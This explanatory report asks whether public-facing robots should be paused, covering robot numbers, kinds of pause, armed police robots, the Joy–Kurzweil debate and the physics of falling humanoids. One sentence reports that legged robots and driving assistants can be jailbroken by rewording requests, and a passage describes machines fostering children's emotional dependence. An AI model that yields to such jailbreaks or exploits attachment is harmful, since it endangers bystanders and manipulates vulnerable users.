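# Should robots that deal with the public be paused? The arguments for and against slowing robots and advanced AI

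## Which robots meet the public, and why some people want them paused

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a program or a learned model to decide what to do, and then acts physically. Household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners are by far the most numerous. Leaving those aside, most robots work in factories and warehouses, near people whose employers trained them to work around robots. A small part of the field, called the fringe in this report, builds public-facing robots, whose normal use brings them near people who have no such training and whose jobs don't involve working with them. These include humanoids, which have a roughly human body plan and usually walk on two legs, as well as talking toys, delivery carts, driverless taxis and police robots.

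Some people want to pause the robots that deal with the public. Whether they have a case depends partly on how these robots work, how many there are, and what they can do so far.

### From written rules to learned models

The most familiar robot is the factory arm. The International Organization for Standardization defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", and the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association, uses that definition for its statistics. This means an arm that can move in at least three independent directions and that its owner can reprogram for a new job.

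Sensors on such an arm measure the angle of each joint. A program compares those angles with the ones a programmer set for that moment of the job, then sends the motors a correction. This loop typically repeats hundreds of times a second or more. A welding arm doesn't need to recognise a car door, because the production line puts every door in the same spot. Safety also depends on the arm's surroundings. A fence stands around it, and a switch cuts the power when someone opens the gate.

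Little of this works on a pavement. No programmer can write a rule for every dog, pushchair and wet kerb, so robot makers increasingly replace parts of the program with a learned model, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect examples, such as recordings of a person steering the robot's arms through a task, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the model's output comes close to what the person did, without anyone writing the behaviour out as rules.

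The newest version borrows from chatbots, which work by repeatedly predicting the next token (a fragment of text). Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe vision-language-action models as applying the same kind of prediction to control. The model takes in a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", both converted into tokens. It then predicts further tokens, some of which stand for movements, such as moving a certain distance left, turning the wrist by a certain amount or closing the gripper. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model predicts again. Text for training chatbots was readily available online, but recordings of robots moving were not. Perlo and colleagues say this shortage of data has traditionally been a bottleneck, which shared datasets now partly relieve.

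The switch to learned models makes failures harder to rule out. When a written program drives a robot's arm into somebody, an engineer can look for the line of code responsible, and roboticists have mathematical methods for checking beforehand that a controller stays within set limits. A learned model has no such line, and its makers can test it only in situations they think of. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will fall. They also cite research showing that four-legged robots and driving assistants already on sale can be jailbroken like chatbots, by wording a request to get round the safeguards. They acknowledge that "embodied AI", the popular name for this technology, is partly a marketing term, and that roboticists have studied safety for decades.

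Sometimes a person makes a robot's decisions. Most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often require teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine from a distance, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Onlookers cannot easily tell when this is happening. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) reports that many viewers suspected hidden operators when a livestream in May 2026 showed humanoids sorting packages for several days.

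### The machines people meet

Humanoids reach the public mostly as performers and guides. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) shows one built by AgiBot, a Shanghai company, demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. Some humanoids are privately owned, and according to the IEEE society, one owner reportedly bought a passenger seat for a humanoid named Stewie on a Southwest Airlines flight from Las Vegas to Dallas. Days later the airline barred human-like and animal-like robots from its cabins and checked baggage, citing their lithium-ion batteries.

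A chatbot toy is a doll or plush animal with a microphone, a loudspeaker and a connection to a language model that composes its replies. Some hardly move and barely count as robots, but they raise one of the main worries about public-facing machines in its simplest form. Delivery robots are small wheeled carts that carry food or parcels along pavements. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself within a set area with no human driver aboard. Police robots are wheeled, tracked or four-legged machines that officers send towards a suspected bomb or into a building, or that patrol a public place. Much of this hardware also has uses outside policing. Global Times (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry cited reconnaissance and bomb disposal as military uses when it announced that exporters of certain legged robots will need licences from 29 December 2026.

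### How large the fringe is

Robots that deal with the public are a small part of robotics. About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, up 9% in a year, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, 354,000 of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

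The federation's figures for service robots, the class that covers most other robots, are less exact. The 238 suppliers in its sample sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, a category that includes both delivery robots and machines that move goods inside warehouses, so there is no separate number for delivery carts on pavements. Hospitality robots came second, and most of them were mobile guides, information points and telepresence machines. The federation does not scale its sample up to the whole industry, so the true totals are presumably higher.

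Robots that meet the public are not a small fringe if consumer robots are counted. According to the same release, companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, close to seven times the world's stock of industrial robots. They are mainly household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners, used around people with no training. The dispute over a pause is not about them, so it makes sense to leave them out of the comparison, but anyone who claims that robots hardly ever meet the public has to say that these machines are excluded.

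Humanoids are the hardest to count. The federation put 2025 sales at about 7,000, counting only full-size models above 140 cm. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) adds that the figure also excludes consumer and military machines. Global Times, citing the Xinhua news agency, reported that Chinese producers alone shipped 14,400 humanoids that year, roughly 80% of the world total. The 140 cm cut-off probably explains much of the gap, since the G1, the most-shipped humanoid of the Chinese maker Unitree, is only about 130 cm tall.

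Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. The lowest is from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another Chinese industry body puts shipments at more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), and an official of China's industry ministry gave the same number for robots produced, with more than 100,000 expected over the full year.

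The estimates differ partly because companies disagree about what counts as a humanoid. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains that Unitree objects to AgiBot, which leads Counterpoint's table, counting robots with a human-looking torso on wheels. Production and shipment figures also differ, and the higher numbers come from Chinese bodies with an industry to promote. The two research firms' estimates are within about 15% of each other, which is some reason to prefer their range, though both firms may be missing the same things in China. Both agree with the Chinese bodies that numbers are rising fast. Smart Analytics Global put the number at only 5,100 for the first half of 2025.

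If the ministry's forecast comes true, the 100,000 humanoids would equal only 2% of the industrial robots already in factories, but about 15% of the industrial robots that the federation expects factories to install that year.

Not all humanoid robots deal with the public. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, entertainment and shows took 33.6% of shipments, data production and research 27%, guiding in public spaces 19%, manufacturing 12.8% and logistics 4.9%. Shows and guiding together made up just over half, or roughly 11,500 robots in six months. The research share is large because movement data is scarce, and buyers use many of these robots to record movements for training the next ones. Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but "commercial" could include robots hired to dance at trade fairs.

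The evidence is thinner for toys and robotaxis. Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry lists AI toys among the devices that have become consumer favourites, but it gives no figure for them. Robotaxis have been common in parts of California for some time. O'Brien (2025), in *‘The question is really just how long it will take’*, described cars from Waymo, a Google affiliate, constantly carrying passengers through the streets near Google's headquarters.

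### What humanoids can and cannot do

Humanoid robots move well but are still clumsy with their hands. Ken Goldberg, a professor of robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that they can do backflips, dance in formation and run a half marathon faster than a human, but still cannot tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Part of the reason is that a rigid body and a flat floor are fairly easy to simulate, so engineers can rehearse a backflip endlessly in software, while a shoelace is harder to simulate because it bends differently every time.

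More broadly, Goldberg thinks companies are building humanoids without putting them to useful work. He reports that about 80% of some 3,000 attendees at a robotics conference in China rejected the claim that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and that the share rose to 90% after a debate. The vote is weaker evidence about the robots' abilities than it looks, because Goldberg credits the shift to a speaker who argued from the history of unemployment. That argument is about economies and would hold even if robots were very capable.

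Some robots have performed practical tasks. Eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock for six days beside a tablet production line, loading and sorting devices to within a millimetre, according to Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* (2026). At a Beijing trade show in August 2026, Tao and Zhang saw a humanoid billed as a firefighter shut a gas valve, cut the power and aim an extinguisher without remote control. But six days on one line is a trial, and exhibitors choose what to show at their own stands. The Xataka article also includes a more telling estimate from Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, who has an incentive to overstate how many robots do real work because his company sells robotic hands. He estimates that of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, only a few thousand did real work and most of the rest were for entertainment.

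Some robots end up in front of the public partly because they lack the skills for other work. A robot that dances well but handles objects badly is more useful in front of a crowd than on an assembly line. Such robots are already appearing in public, although the IEEE society notes that safety standards for humanoids are still being developed.

### Two questions, four reasons, two objections

People who argue about stopping robots are often arguing about different things. One question is whether governments, cities or companies should pause some or all public-facing robots until a set date or until some condition is met. The other is whether the world should slow advanced robots and AI as a whole, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A person can support either without the other, for example by wanting delivery carts off the pavement while having no objection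 to AI research. The powers needed also differ, since a city council may be able to stop a delivery company but cannot slow a laboratory on another continent. Because robots now run on models related to the ones inside chatbots, a slowdown in AI would probably affect robots too, while a pause on street robots would barely affect AI laboratories.

People who want public-facing robots paused give four main reasons. The first is injury, since a heavy machine can fall on, strike or run over someone. The second is emotional manipulation. People, especially children, may become attached to machines that talk or look alive, and a company can exploit that attachment. In late 2026 China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard that would bar humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence, although it did not propose halting sales. The third is lack of consent, because passers-by never agreed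 to share a pavement with a robot or to appear on its cameras. The fourth is harm that nobody could have named or measured before the technology was in use. Some critics also doubt the products themselves, including the roboticist Séverin Lemaignan and colleagues, who criticise the hype around humanoids.

Opponents of a pause make two main objections. The first is that people would go without the machines' benefits for as long as the pause lasted, such as rides for those who cannot drive themselves. The second is that a pause is impractical, either because nobody could enforce it or because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind rivals who continued.

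## What counts as a pause, and which robots it would cover

Among people who want public-facing robots paused, one may want a city to stop issuing permits for a few months, while another may want all companies to stop building humanoids until further notice. Here, a pause means a temporary stop to a stated activity, with an end date or a condition for restarting. A moratorium is a pause that a government or other body formally imposes. A particular pause is defined by what stops, whom it applies to, what triggers it, how long it lasts, and what ends it.

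### The five questions

When a proposal for a pause is vague, it is usually vague about what would stop. A pause could apply to research, training the robot's model, manufacture, sale, use, or expansion into new places, and stopping one of these leaves the others free to continue. A moratorium on selling chatbot toys, which California lawmakers considered in 2026, would not affect toys that children already have. A city's halt on delivery robots, such as Glendale's, leaves the company free to build more of them and run them in other towns. If a regulator freezes new robotaxi permits, the cars that already have permits keep driving. The 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months would have left every existing chatbot running.

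Who a pause applies to depends mostly on who has the authority to order it. A city council decides what its own police department buys but has no say over federal agents working in the same streets. A company can stop its own fleet in an afternoon, but not a competitor's.

A pause can respond to an accident or to a forecast of harm. After an accident, investigators know roughly what went wrong and what has to change before the robots return. A forecast gives them much less to go on, so a pause based on one needs its exit condition (what must be true before the activity restarts) spelled out in advance.

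A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. A set date is predictable, but it may arrive before anyone has learned more about the risks. A condition ties the restart to evidence, provided that somebody can check it. "Until the robots are safe" is too vague to be a condition, because it names no test, no passing score and nobody to run the test. It also matters whether the pause lapses or continues if nobody acts. If it lapses, the regulator has to show that the danger remains in order to extend it. If it continues, the company has to show that the danger has passed, which a small company may not be able to afford.

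### Measures that resemble a pause

A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. The label supporters use doesn't reliably show whether they are proposing a pause or a ban. A 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) called for a "prohibition", but only until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and the public strongly backed it. That makes it a pause, perhaps a very long one. Conversely, a pause with an exit condition that nobody could ever meet is a ban in practice.

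In a recall, the maker responds to a known defect by repairing, replacing or taking back machines that customers already have, and it may go on selling a corrected version. A licence lets those who get permission continue an activity, though it works like a pause for applicants who are still waiting and like a ban if the authority never approves anyone. A safety standard, such as China's proposed rule on emotional dependence, sets out how a machine must work and leaves compliant machines on sale. A government can combine a standard with a pause by forbidding sales until the standard exists. A slowdown lets an activity continue at a deliberately reduced pace, for example by capping the number of robotaxis or keeping them off freeways.

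Six recent measures illustrate these differences. In February 2026 Atlanta's city council sent back to committee a proposed 180-day moratorium on new alcohol licence applications in the Edgewood corridor, where a mass shooting in July 2025 had killed one person and injured ten, as Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reported. In October the council took up a measure against autonomous police weapons, described in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘Robots with guns’* (2026). San Francisco banned its police robots from using deadly force in 2022, according to Fortune (2022). A New York bill, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), would stop the city's police from using armed robots. China will require licences to export certain legged robots. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two years to work on rules for autonomous weapons, as reported in Anews'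 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

| Measure | What stops | For whom | Trigger | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta alcohol licences (proposed February 2026) | The city accepting new applications | Would-be sellers in one corridor | A mass shooting, then a task force's advice | 180 days | The date |
| Atlanta H.A.L.T. Act (October 2026) | The city buying or accepting autonomous weapons | City government, including police | A forecast that military technology will reach police | Open-ended | A later council vote |
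| San Francisco police policy (December 2022) | Robots using deadly force | City police | A state law requiring approval of police equipment | Open-ended | A later vote by the city |
| New York Introduction 871 (proposed April 2026) | Police use of armed robots, and robot use likely to injure | City police | No incident named | Open-ended | A later council vote |
| Chinese export licensing (from 29 December 2026) | Exporting certain legged robots without a licence | Exporters | The robots' military uses | Open-ended | A licence for each approved exporter |
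| Geneva mandate (November 2026) | Nothing | 128 countries | More than a decade of talks | Two years | The experts' recommendations |

Only the alcohol measure is a pause. The Geneva mandate sets a time limit on the diplomats' talks, but countries may go on building the weapons in the meantime.

The two Atlanta measures are useful to compare because council member Liliana Bakhtiari backed the task force recommendations that included the alcohol moratorium and also wrote the armed-robot measure. The city presumably means to keep licensing bars, and the 180-day moratorium would give it time to work out how. Bakhtiari's armed-robot measure had no similar provision for allowing the robots later.

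### Why supporters want a permanent line for armed robots

H.A.L.T. stands for Human Authority over Lethal Technology. Bakhtiari introduced the act after Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced an "Autonomous Warfare Command" in late September 2026 to speed up the military's adoption of robots, drones and AI. According to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful* (2026), the act would stop the city from buying or accepting weaponised AI systems and autonomous weapons. The word "accepting" matters because American police departments also receive surplus military equipment without buying it. Atlanta's police have no autonomous weapons, and Bakhtiari argues that the council should act before they get any. The council adopted the act at a heated session on 19 October, according to Ritchie's *Atlanta City Council halts ‘robots with guns,’ endorses Starbucks boycott* (2026).

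Bakhtiari's slogan, no "robots with guns", doesn't quite match the act. The act might not cover a robot with a gun that an officer steers and fires from a distance, because the robot makes no decision of its own. The New York bill would, since it covers any police robot armed with a weapon, and any other use of a robot that is substantially likely to cause physical injury. But Bakhtiari told WSB-TV that her act would reach drones that fire Tasers, which are not meant to kill. An executive at Axon, the Taser's maker, has discussed such drones as a future possibility. Atlanta's wording is closer to the concern of people who object to machines making lethal decisions, while people who worry about police hurting someone from a safe distance should prefer New York's.

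A later vote can reverse these bans. San Francisco banned lethal police robots a week after authorising them. Fortune reported that some officials wanted to keep the authorisation and argued that nothing substantive had changed, but the policy containing the ban advanced unanimously. The policy still let police use robots to inspect dangerous scenes. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted robots armed with shotguns, but dropped the idea after public opposition and chose pepper spray.

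The latest international push came on 25 August 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, renewed an appeal they had first made three years earlier. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Their appeal stops short of a blanket ban on autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Those others would presumably include systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

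The November talks in Geneva fell short of that. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have joined, where a single country can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported adopting such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the compromise, a group of government experts are to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said it postponed the problem for two more years, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

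This is a small step forward from the previous review conference, in December 2021, when governments agreed only to spend ten days of the following year considering proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking more. The organisation suggested that governments write a separate treaty outside the convention, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. A separate treaty needs no consensus, but it binds only the countries that join, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

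Supporters of a permanent ban have several reasons for it, and some of those reasons are compatible with a pause. Bakhtiari's is not, because she objects on principle. She told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that no machine should have the ability to make lethal decisions. A pause that depended on an accuracy test might end once engineers showed that an armed robot shot the wrong person less often than police officers do. Her objection would be just as strong after that, so no exit condition could satisfy someone who holds her view.

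The Red Cross also objects that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. According to WFTV, it contrasts them with a bullet, whose path follows from where the shooter aimed. Engineers could, in principle, make a weapon predictable enough to fall outside the prohibition, as long as it did not target people. So the ban on unpredictable weapons works much like a pause that ends once a condition is met.

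Another reason is that a weapon is hard to get rid of once armies have it. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) describes a 2017 open letter in which founders and chief executives of nearly 100 robotics and AI companies made this argument, comparing autonomous weapons to a Pandora's box that would be hard to close. A temporary stop on use is weak protection against this, because states could build up stocks during the pause and wait for it to end. According to Human Rights Watch, China's support for new law in 2021 covered only the use of such weapons, which would not restrict their development.

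Jerome Monceaux, who signed the 2017 letter, was a founder of Aldebaran, which made the small humanoid robots Nao and Pepper to talk with people. He evidently saw no conflict between building robots for the public and banning armed ones.

Someone who judges weapons only by who lives and who dies would oppose a permanent ban on robots that choose to kill, because it could one day lead to more deaths, and would prefer a pause with a strict accuracy test. Keaten reports that Ukraine wants to arm its ground robots to relieve outnumbered infantry, although those efforts have been limited so far. Whether a pause is enough depends on whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose to kill a person, which no trial can settle. Few people think a delivery cart is wrong in itself. Most complaints about public-facing robots concern things that better engineering or rules could change, so a pause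 suits these robots better than a ban. Talking toys may be an exception, if the complaint is that no machine should pose as a child's friend.

### Joy, Kurzweil and how much to give up

People have argued about how widely to draw such a line since at least April 2000, when Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired magazine. In it, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics.

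Joy's reasoning rests on self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism, a molecule-sized machine or a sufficiently advanced robot might copy itself, so a single accident could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought the new technologies would need little more than knowledge, so small groups or individuals could use them to cause mass destruction. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, and thought it would be a small step from there to robots that build improved copies of themselves.

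Joy rejected emigrating into space because he thought it would abandon most people and the danger might follow the emigrants anyway. He also rejected defensive shields, which he thought would be about as dangerous as the things they defended against. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. In terms of the five questions, he wanted the stop at the earliest stage, research. It would bind everyone and have no planned end.

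Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them, reasoning that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy, and an international convention followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, and argued that it becomes harder when forbidden activity is hard to tell from permitted activity. In genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, commercial and military uses are hard to separate. He expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

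The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real but disagreed about what he called granularity, meaning how large a piece of technology to give up at once. He thought that giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible, and that giving up a whole field was almost as bad. Nanotechnology, for instance, grows out of a general trend towards smaller parts, which many unrelated groups pursue for different reasons, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Benefits and dangers also come out of the same laboratories, so stopping bioengineering would stop cancer treatments too. And he thought a broad prohibition would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

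Kurzweil supported narrow prohibitions, such as a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers not build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which such devices carry no instructions for copying themselves and have to fetch them from a secure central server. If something goes wrong, the operator can refuse to send the instructions.

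Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Kurzweil described Joy as wanting to halt broad fields, but Joy wrote of giving up "certain" technologies, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. Kurzweil named two things to prohibit, but Joy never said where to draw the line.

Others rejected relinquishment more flatly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the futurist Max More called it a utopian fantasy that would become a dystopia once governments tried to enforce it. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are relatively easy to detect. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could decide in advance which inventions to forgo, arguing that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for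 society on balance. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reproduces his argument.

These objections are much weaker against a pause on public-facing robots. Kurzweil's point about work going underground applies to research, which people can do in secret, but hardly to a robotaxi service, which has to pick up passengers on public streets. Dertouzos's point counts against any condition for ending a pause that requires a technology to be good for society overall. But a regulator can measure something narrower within months, such as how often a cart blocks a wheelchair.

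Joy's test, self-replication, would not cover any of today's public-facing robots, because none of them builds copies of itself. Their software is a partial exception, because when a company sends the same learned model to every machine it operates, a single fault reaches all of them at once. But the company controls the update and usually has some way to take its machines out of service, so a connected fleet is similar to Merkle's design. A toy or household robot that works without a connection is harder to stop once it has been sold.

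### Criteria for the fringe

Kurzweil advises drawing lines narrowly, but that leaves open where to draw them. The definition of a public-facing robot is a start, but it also covers robot vacuum cleaners. Four more criteria seem to capture what worries people: whether those near the machine chose to be there, how vulnerable they are, how much force the machine has, and whether the harm it might do can be undone.

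Two easy cases suggest that these criteria are sensible. A robot vacuum cleaner does well on almost all of them, because its owner chose it, it can hardly hurt anyone, and it mostly damages things like rugs. An armed police robot fails all of them, because the person it confronts did not choose the encounter and may be in no state to respond sensibly, and the robot is equipped to do harm that may be irreversible.

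The cases in between are harder, but force, at least, can be roughly calculated. The energy of a fall is mass times gravitational acceleration times height, so a 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up would release roughly 600 joules (70 × 9.8 × 0.9) if it toppled over. The energy of a moving machine is half its mass times the square of its speed. A loaded 200 kg hospital cart moving at one metre per second, a slow walk, has 100 joules, and a 2,300 kg car at 50 km/h has about 220,000, some 360 times as much as the falling humanoid. A half-kilogram toy bear that drops a metre from a shelf has about five. The masses and speeds are only plausible examples, and energy leaves out some dangers, such as a mechanical hand that squeezes too hard.

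| Machine | Did those nearby choose it? | How vulnerable are they? | Energy in a fall or collision | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a warehouse | Partly: it comes with the job | Trained adults | About 600 joules | Not always |
| The same humanoid in a home | The buyer did; children and visitors did not | Anyone, including toddlers and frail relatives | About 600 joules | Not always |
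| Hospital delivery robot | Patients did not | Many are ill or unsteady | About 100 joules | Usually, but a fall can disable a frail patient |
| Talking bear | A parent did, for the child | Young children | About 5 joules | Unknown for attachment; not for leaked recordings |
| Robotaxi | Riders did; pedestrians did not | Everyone on the street | About 220,000 joules | Not when someone dies |

The bear's ranking changes the most between criteria. It is the safest machine in the table by force but among the most worrying by vulnerability, because a four-year-old may not understand that a friendly voice belongs to a company's product. A law that defined dangerous robots by weight or speed would not cover it.

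The two humanoids raise a different conflict, between choice and training. They are the same machine and would fall just as heavily, so force cannot separate them. Choice is arguably a reason to leave the home robot out of a pause, since its owner bought it, while a warehouse worker may have had no say in the employer's decision. Yet most people would expect a pause to apply in the home, because nobody there has been trained and a toddler may be asleep on the floor. Much of the distinction that might seem to rest on choice therefore rests on training, which the definition of a public-facing robot relies on.

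People in a hospital have little choice about encountering a delivery robot, and many of them are vulnerable, but the force it can exert is fairly low. Unlike a pavement cart, it operates within an institution that is responsible for both the robot and the people around it. A hospital can keep the robot off a ward for confused patients without asking a legislature. That makes a general pause less necessary, if hospitals use that power.

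Any rule for combining the criteria gives some odd results. A pause on every machine that fails at least one criterion would cover all five machines, including the warehouse humanoid, and by the same reasoning forklifts and ordinary cars. A pause on only the machines that fail all four would cover the home humanoid (from a child's point of view) and the robotaxi (from a pedestrian's), but not the talking bear, one of the few robots for which legislators have proposed a moratorium.

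The robotaxi shows a larger gap in the criteria, since everything in its row is also true of a taxi with a human driver. The criteria describe how bad the harm could be and who could suffer it, but not how often it happens or whether the machine is worse than what it replaces. For robotaxis, answering those questions takes crash records.

Even so, each criterion points to a different kind of pause. If the complaint is that nobody nearby agreed to the machine, it makes sense to stop its use in that place and let the people who live there decide. If the users are vulnerable, the state can stop sales for that group and still let adults buy. If the machine uses too much force, the pause can last until it passes a physical test, which is a very clear condition for ending it. Harm that cannot be undone is a reason to pause before the machines go into use, because a later pause would not help people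 who had already been harmed.

None of this fits a single pause on "humanoids" or "robots". A pause on manufacturing humanoids would stop production for warehouses as well as homes. A pause on using them in homes would be better targeted, but inspectors can't check living rooms, so in practice the government would have to forbid sellers to supply households.

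## Should humanoid robots be kept away from people until safety standards exist?

Humanoids are the public-facing robots with the simplest physical argument for a pause. It has four premises:

1. A full-size walking robot can seriously injure someone.
2. The usual remedy for a misbehaving machine, cutting its power, makes a balancing machine fall.
3. No standard yet exists for certifying such a robot for use among people.
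4. A machine that can seriously injure people should stay away from them until somebody can certify it.

If all four premises are true, full-size walking robots should be kept away from people for now. The argument doesn't apply to robots behind a fence, and it doesn't require that anyone has already been hurt. The physics is sound, but the premise about standards is partly wrong, which affects how a pause could end.

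### What happens when the power goes off

A factory arm is fixed to the floor, so it stays upright when someone cuts the power. A humanoid stands only as long as its motors keep correcting its balance. One that loses power "can fall over and crush you", says Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore in *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished.

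According to the same report, some humanoids now approach 200 pounds, or 91 kg. If a 91 kg robot falls over and its centre of mass drops from about 0.9 metres above the floor to 0.1 metres, the fall releases 91 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 710 joules. That is about the same energy as a 7.25 kg bowling ball dropped from ten metres.

The floor and the robot's frame would absorb much of that energy, so a bystander would not receive all of it. But the top of a toppling object moves fastest. If a rigid pole 1.75 metres tall tips over from upright, its tip hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (the square root of 3 × 9.8 × 1.75), or 26 km/h. The fall takes a second or two, which is enough time for an alert adult to step back but perhaps not for a toddler or someone with a walking frame.

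Even an emergency stop button is a hard problem for humanoids. At the Automate 2025 trade show, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained that the industry didn't have one, according to Tech Briefs (2025). She said there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with people without handling the same objects. Wheeled warehouse robots achieve this by stopping before they touch anything. She said that doesn't work for a humanoid because its main value is in touching things.

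In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot meant to solve the problem. It watches for people and then moves aside, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting down before the power is cut helps a lot, because if the centre of mass of a 91 kg robot has only 0.3 metres left to drop, the fall releases about 270 joules. But the robot needs working motors and a working controller to sit down, so this doesn't help if the battery fails in mid-step.

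Neura Robotics, a German company, has a different solution for its 80 kg humanoid. If the robot can't recover its balance, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", in Mint's paraphrase of the founder, David Reger. That should protect someone standing a metre away, but the fall still releases around 630 joules, and a frail person leaning on the robot for support wouldn't be protected. Both descriptions come from the makers, and Agility's public demonstration is a promotional video.

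### Why Brooks stays three metres away

The best-known version of the argument comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and other robots. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

He explains that today's humanoids don't walk the way people do. Human legs are springy, and their tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next. Humanoids are stiff and have powerful electric motors, which pump in energy whenever the robot starts to tip. If the correction works, the legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the legs may swing through the air with that energy, and anything in the way gets "a really solid whack of metal". The 710 joules from gravity may therefore understate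 the danger, because the motors add more energy.

Brooks also explains why feeling safe around small humanoids is misleading about larger ones. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight (2 × 2 × 2). He concludes that the motors then have to put in eight times as much energy, or more if the legs need to be proportionally thicker to carry the weight. A fall involves 16 times as much energy, because the robot is eight times as heavy and falls from twice the height.

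Real robots don't follow this scaling exactly. Unitree's G1, which is common at Chinese shows, is 130 cm tall and weighs roughly 35 kg. If its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, it releases around 200 joules, so the 91 kg robot releases about three and a half times as much. The difference is still large, but much smaller than Brooks's factor of eight, because the G1 is well over half the height of an adult.

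Brooks doesn't show how he arrived at 3 metres, but the distance makes sense. A robot 1.75 metres tall with its arms stretched out could reach a little over 2 metres as it fell, and it might stumble a step or two first. He was once too close to one of Agility's earlier robots when it fell, and he has not gone near a walking one since. He also has a commercial interest, since his companies make robots that don't walk.

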